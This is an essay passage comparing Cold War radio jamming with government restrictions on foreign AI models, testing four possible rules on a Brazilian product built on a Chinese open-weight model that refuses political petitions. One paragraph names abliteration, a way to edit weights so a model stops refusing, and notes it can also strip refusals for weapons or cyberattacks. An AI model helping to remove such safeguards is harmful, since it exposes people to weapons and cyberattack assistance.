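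Both broadcasters survived. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty sued, a federal judge ordered the agency to release money, and the European Union added an emergency grant of €5.5 million in May 2025. The same judge ordered the agency to restore VOA, but by that summer VOA was producing programmes in only a handful of its nearly 50 languages.

The Russian government evidently still thought Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty worth blocking. Human Rights Watch reports that in February 2026 its address disappeared from Russia's national domain registry, along with those of YouTube, WhatsApp and at least ten other sites. A browser that relies on this registry cannot find a site that is missing from it. Mironenko argues that almost no one would have noticed if the station had closed in 2005, but that it became important again in the 2010s as censorship of Russian media increased. The U.S. government nevertheless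 did the worst damage to the stations in these years.

### Mixed motives

Most restrictions on foreign AI systems serve several purposes, though officials usually give only one reason. The conditions a government sets for restoring access are often a better guide to what it wants than its announcement of the restriction.

| Measure | Main stated reasons | What allows access |
|---|---|---|
| China's registration rule | Security and "core socialist values" | Passing an assessment that covers political content |
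| South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek | Personal data | Better privacy practices |
| Russia's 2026 law | Safety, technological independence and competitiveness | Russian ownership, Russian data centres and "traditional" values |
| US order on Fable 5 | National security | A better filter and cooperation with the government |

South Korea's case is the simplest, because downloads of DeepSeek resumed after the company changed how it handled data. The American case also mostly fits the stated concern, though the promise to cooperate on future models goes well beyond fixing one flaw.

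Russia's conditions combine rules on trade, data and speech, so no single motive explains them all. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian software company InfoWatch, thinks the law mainly protects Sberbank and Yandex, according to bne IntelliNews. She has a stake because she lobbies for other Russian technology companies, but the ownership rule does favour domestic developers regardless of their models' political output.

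China's relay warning is the hardest to interpret, because either privacy or political control alone could explain it. The security ministry wrote about leaks and stolen data, which are real risks when an anonymous operator stores a company's source code. But the warning also steers developers towards platforms that the state can supervise.

Historians can check what Soviet spokesmen said about the end of VOA jamming against the memorandum that proposed ending it. The public record on the AI measures so far consists mostly of what government spokesmen have said.

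## Reasoning by analogy: what radio suggests about rules for AI

Governments are making rules for foreign AI systems before anyone knows how well those rules will work. The radio contest is over, so people look to it for guidance. Some predict, for example, that blocking foreign AI will fail because jamming failed. Others make a moral or legal judgement, such as that blocking a chatbot is wrong because jamming was wrong.

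A prediction from precedent needs an accurate account of what happened, an explanation of why, and evidence that the same causes are at work again. The prediction that blocking AI will fail as jamming did is weak on all three counts. Jamming probably reduced listening, so it didn't fail completely. It fell short largely because the Soviet Union was so big, and a country's size would not make a website harder to block.

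Judging whether a block is justified depends more on principle. If jamming was wrong because it kept adults from information they had chosen, the same objection applies to blocking a chatbot, however cheap the block is. Anyone who applies that principle to one government has to apply it to every other, including their own.

### Five features compared

The table compares shortwave radio with a chatbot on a foreign company's servers and with an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded.

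| Feature | Shortwave radio | Hosted chatbot | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for blocking? | The jamming state | Mostly internet providers, the AI company and its customers | The state, if it hunts for copies; businesses, if it bans products |
| Can a government trace use? | Not through the receiver | Yes, if it can get the service's records | Not if the model runs offline |
| Who decides the content? | The station's editors | The developer, but only in part | The developer until release, then anyone who retrains the model |
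| Does it work after the border closes? | Yes, where jamming is weak | No | Yes, but without updates |
| Does the sender want the audience? | Usually | Sometimes | Usually, and it can't recall copies later |

Governments that jammed radio paid for their own transmitters, but a government that regulates a foreign company can pass most of the expense on to the company. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026), a law review article, cites TikTok's plan to spend €12 billion on meeting European data-protection requirements. Blocking a service also hurts its domestic users. Listeners who lost the BBC mostly missed news and entertainment, but a programmer who loses a chatbot loses a tool used for work. Complaints from businesses may therefore restrain governments more than the cost of blocking.

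A right to receive information means less to someone whose questions are stored under their name than it did to a radio listener, whose set kept no record of what they heard. The US Supreme Court thought that even having to return a postcard to receive communist mail would deter readers, and a chatbot account reveals far more than a postcard. A rule that guaranteed access to foreign AI without protecting users' records would leave users without the privacy that radio listeners had by default.

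A government could hold a radio station responsible for every word it broadcast, but an AI developer doesn't write each answer, so outsiders have to test a sample of the answers.

Downloaded models are most like radio when a government closes the border, because they keep working. But a radio in Moscow could pick up that evening's news, whereas a downloaded model has no information about events after its training unless it can search the web. After a few years behind a closed border, it would still be useful for writing and programming but a poor source of news.

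Radio offers the least guidance on cases where access is restricted at the sending end. Broadcasters wanted to be heard, so the free-flow principle was aimed at governments that blocked incoming programmes. In June 2026, the United States made Anthropic withhold Fable 5 from foreigners. A rule that applied only to receiving states would not have covered this restriction, because the sending state imposed it.

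### Digital Berlin Walls

Chander, who teaches law at Georgetown University, criticizes barriers that differ from jamming, which he calls "Digital Berlin Walls". He writes that national firewalls once kept foreign information out, but governments now use them to keep their citizens' data in the country and away from foreign intelligence services. Some governments require local companies as well as local servers, since a foreign owner might have to obey its own government.

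The Berlin Wall stopped people from leaving, so the name suits controls on outgoing data better than it suits jamming. With a hosted chatbot, restricting outgoing data and blocking incoming information are nearly the same, because questions go out and answers come back over the same connection. When Italy's regulator told DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, it in effect also told the company to stop answering them.

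His main AI example is an American rule of January 2025 that would have sorted the world into three groups by access to advanced American AI. Eighteen jurisdictions would have had nearly unrestricted access, 23 countries under American arms embargoes would have had almost none, and most others, including Switzerland and Greece, would have needed licences. The rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

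Chander argues that such walls do little to stop spying, because foreign agencies can hack, recruit insiders or buy data from brokers. Hackers took the personal records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office without owning an American company. This is a good argument against relying on ownership rules, but a government can guard against both hackers and foreign owners. A foreign owner can also influence what users see, which someone who steals personnel records can't. Chander notes that another law professor, Ganesh Sitaraman, defends limits on foreign platforms by pointing to a long history of similar restrictions. That history doesn't show that the restrictions worked.

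He is more convincing about the power these controls give the government that imposes them. Under a draft agreement meant to keep TikTok in the United States, American officials would have approved the board of the company's new US data unit and could have demanded changes to its source code. TikTok and its Chinese parent tried to add a clause preventing officials from demanding changes to the recommendations merely because they disliked the content. An agreement intended to stop the Chinese government from shaping what Americans saw could have let the US government do so.

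Chander led two court briefs for scholars opposing the law that required TikTok's sale or ban, so he is not neutral on the subject. But he thinks governments should limit their spying on foreigners, and he applies this rule to the United States as well as China.

### What autocrats fear

A different argument favours using open information as a weapon. *Authoritarians Keep Telling Us What They Fear. We Should Listen*, published in Just Security, measured the tone of official statements and state media in countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The language was more hostile in response to information measures than to diplomatic, military or economic ones. Criticism of Russian censorship, for example, drew a more negative response than a NATO exercise in the Baltics.

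The researchers also point to North Korea, which has shelled South Korean loudspeakers and fired on balloons carrying leaflets but has never used force in response to economic sanctions. They conclude that democracies should support independent journalists, VPNs and satellite internet, and should focus more on attacking the controls than on pushing particular messages.

Hostile language is weak evidence of fear. A report accusing a government of censorship is an insult, and governments may answer insults more angrily than tariffs. The researchers cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that governments use public statements to strengthen their bargaining position, but if so, the anger may be partly for show. North Korea's shelling is better evidence because it risked escalation. Even so, a government can fear something harmless. East German officials tore down antennas that probably brought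 in programmes that made people more content.

The argument is also hard to apply evenly. If helping people get round censorship is right in principle, China could justifiably fund tools that help Europeans get round the EU's ban on RT. The researchers could reply that they support truthful reporting and that RT spreads falsehoods, but somebody has to decide which sources are truthful. The Soviet delegate at the UN in 1950 also claimed to be protecting his people from lies. A more consistent version of the argument would defend people's access to any lawful source and accept that the EU's ban is an information control that needs justifying.

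### Sovereignty in Chinese and Russian policy

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on countries that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries that receive it. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs, as well as obstructing other countries' AI development through exclusive groups or technological monopolies.

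Beijing could follow most of this without much difficulty. Suppose Brazil required every chatbot sold there to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square crackdown accurately. Under the initiative's own wording, a Chinese company would have to comply, and China's rules on generative AI wouldn't prevent it from doing so. It's less clear whether Beijing would tolerate such answers from a Chinese company. Its officials have also held talks about limiting foreign access to advanced Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about obstruction.

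Russian officials make the broader claim that foreign AI threatens the country's values. Small Wars Journal's *AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces this idea to the Moscow protests of December 2011, which Vladimir Putin took as a sign that Western values could destabilize his government. Russia's 2014 military doctrine listed information activity that undermined "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat. In 2024 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that ChatGPT and the Russian model GigaChat had different understandings of good and evil.

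Russia does not follow this rule abroad. RT's mirror channels on Telegram reached millions of Europeans while Russia was restricting Telegram at home. OpenAI also found that a network linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blogging operation, was using ChatGPT to write posts for audiences in Africa and elsewhere. Rybar's work is weaker evidence of state policy than RT's, and Small Wars Journal leaves open whether anyone coordinates these activities centrally. But if the Russian government believed every country had a right to protect its values from foreign influence, it would at least stop RT, its own broadcaster, from evading the EU's ban.

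The best case for sovereignty comes from countries that build few AI systems of their own. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which could give countries some independence without blocking anything. That answers the usual objection that information sovereignty gives the choice to the government instead of its citizens.

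American policy isn't consistent either. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* (2024), an essay by a former State Department intelligence official, recalls that the United States let Radio Moscow through because it didn't seem dangerous. When TikTok became popular, Washington tried to force its sale, partly because officials feared that Beijing would use it to spread propaganda. The essay points out that foreign governments have no First Amendment rights. However, the free-flow principle was meant to protect the people receiving the information.

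### One model and four possible rules

The Cold War contest over radio broadcasts suggests four rules for AI: prior consent, a duty not to interfere, disclosure of origin, and reciprocal bargains. A downloaded model is the closest AI equivalent of a shortwave broadcast, so it is a fair case for testing these rules.

Suppose a Brazilian software company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and builds a writing assistant on it. A customer asks the assistant to draft a petition to the government of a Chinese city. The assistant refuses, although it would write the same petition to a Canadian city. The Chinese developer trained this refusal into the weights, and the Brazilian company did not ask for it and may not know about it.

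**Prior consent.** Under this rule, the Chinese developer would need Brazil's agreement before making the model available there. If Brazil refused, the developer couldn't keep a freely copied file out of the country. The Brazilian company could comply by getting its product approved before selling it. So in practice, prior consent for open-weight models would become a domestic licence, much like China's registration rule.

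A Brazilian regulator could test the product, but to judge its political answers, officials would need a list of political questions and acceptable replies. A later government could use the same list to suppress criticism of itself. Small companies might give up on the model because they couldn't afford to wait for approval. The rule is easier to enforce for a hosted service, since the developer can refuse users in a country that hasn't agreed. People who lose access would then have to persuade their own government to allow it again.

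The radio treaties prohibited interference with a properly registered station, whatever it broadcast. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid governments from disabling, corrupting or secretly altering a foreign system that people are using lawfully. Any government could comply by leaving such systems alone. Few governments would accept a broader rule that also banned ordinary blocking, because it would stop privacy regulators from suspending a service that mishandled personal data.

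The narrow rule would do nothing about the refused petition. Nobody is tampering with the company's model or drowning out another one, and the company can switch models. The rule would matter more if a government secretly altered the file on a download site. Outsiders could detect the change by comparing copies, but finding out who made it would be harder than tracing a jamming signal.

The Brazilian company could also try to remove the refusals. One method, called abliteration, edits a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse. It takes little work, but it can also remove refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Training the model further on acceptable political answers would be more precise but take more work. Neither method would reliably correct answers that repeat official accounts instead of refusing. A law that banned removing any safeguard could make matters worse by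 protecting the political refusals as well as the useful ones.

**Disclosure of origin.** Radio stations usually identified themselves, but covert propaganda depended on hiding its source. In the 1980s the KGB persuaded many people in Africa that the United States had created HIV, partly by bribing newspaper editors to print the story. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* proposes that the American government identify the foreign origin of such material and ask platforms to label or block it. The essay warns against letting officials order its removal, because they could abuse that power.

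The Brazilian company could easily state which model it had used. If it didn't, outsiders might still find out, as they did with the Russian models built on Qwen. But a useful notice would describe what the model refuses. The customer would learn little from the words "based on a Chinese model" about how the model would handle the petition, because American models also refuse some political requests and a Chinese model may work well for most jobs.

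Anyone with the weights could test for this by changing only the country in a request. The rarer the restriction, the more requests they would need. If it affects 1 in 100 questions of a certain kind, about 300 randomly chosen questions of that kind give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If it affects 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. An automated test can ask that many, though a program can count refusals much more easily than it can recognize a slanted account.

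Disclosure would take the company some time and might drive away a few customers, but nobody would lose access to the model. Governments would have to accept the same rule for their own material. A requirement that AI systems label state-funded sources would apply to the BBC, VOA and Deutsche Welle as well as RT. A good label would also tell readers whether the government controls the newsroom.

Two governments could strike a reciprocal bargain to admit each other's AI systems, or to stop some practice that both dislike. Chander's example is a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised to curb cyberespionage. A study nine months later found a sharp drop in Chinese attacks on American companies. In 2018 an American intelligence official accused China of breaking the agreement but also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since it was made. The agreement may not have caused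 the whole drop, but it still has a better record than most UN resolutions on broadcasting.

Brazil could offer Chinese developers easier access to government contracts in return for models that do not refuse political questions. The developers could retrain their models, and Brazil could test each version before accepting it. Brazil alone may be too small a market to persuade them, but several countries could negotiate together. Copies of older versions would still refuse such questions, whatever the governments agreed.

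Bargains can also leave out the people who most need them. The Soviet offer at Reykjavik covered VOA but not Radio Liberty, and a deal between Washington and Beijing might not help a customer in Brazil. Reciprocity can mean retaliation as well as bargaining. China created a list of "unreliable" foreign companies in September 2020, after American orders against TikTok and WeChat. Justice William Brennan rejected reciprocity as a reason to restrict speech in the 1965 case on communist mail, writing that the lack of free speech in the sending countries "can never justify emulating the practice of restrictive régimes".

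Disclosure suits the petition case best of the four rules, because the company can comply without the developer's help and outsiders can check the result. But the customer still doesn't get a petition. A bargain could fix that in future versions, but only if Brazil could offer something that China's government and developers wanted.

### The proposals of late 2026

The main international proposals of November 2026 barely touch on these questions. Nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The full text, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers the evaluation of advanced models, accountability and warnings about serious incidents. It doesn't mention blocking foreign AI, withholding it or using it to spread state media. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI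 firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call is too weak even on the subjects it covers.

In a passage that bears on the Brazilian company, the developers who signed acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, "including abliteration", but also want to preserve the benefits of open weights. They were presumably thinking of safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. The passage doesn't distinguish these from political refusals, but any rule based on it should.

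In February 2025, the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* had already promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the reference but found no concrete measures to support it. The 2026 call is a narrower document about the most advanced models, so its omission of the subject doesn't prove that governments have lost interest.

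*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for Britain's proposed Manchester Compact: humans should be able to control AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI does good. None of these deals with information crossing borders. Britain wants the G20, which includes China, Russia and the United States, to agree the compact in 2027. Those governments may find it easier to agree that AI shouldn't escape human control than on what AI may tell people about them.

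UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to the subject. On 23 November he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI had "turbocharged" the spread of falsehoods, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. As remedies, he proposed that people rebuild trust in person and that technology companies detect disinformation campaigns. He didn't propose limits on what governments may send, block or withhold.

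A government could raise the blocking of foreign AI in the UN process as a human rights issue, because human rights include the right to receive information from abroad. Guterres named human rights as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He won't pursue the issue himself, since he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

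The Paris Call may offer a quicker route to disclosure. Its signers agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They could include tests for political refusals without negotiating a new treaty. No Chinese developer signed, but anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading such models, did sign, and it could show the results beside each model so that a company in Brazil could read them before downloading it.
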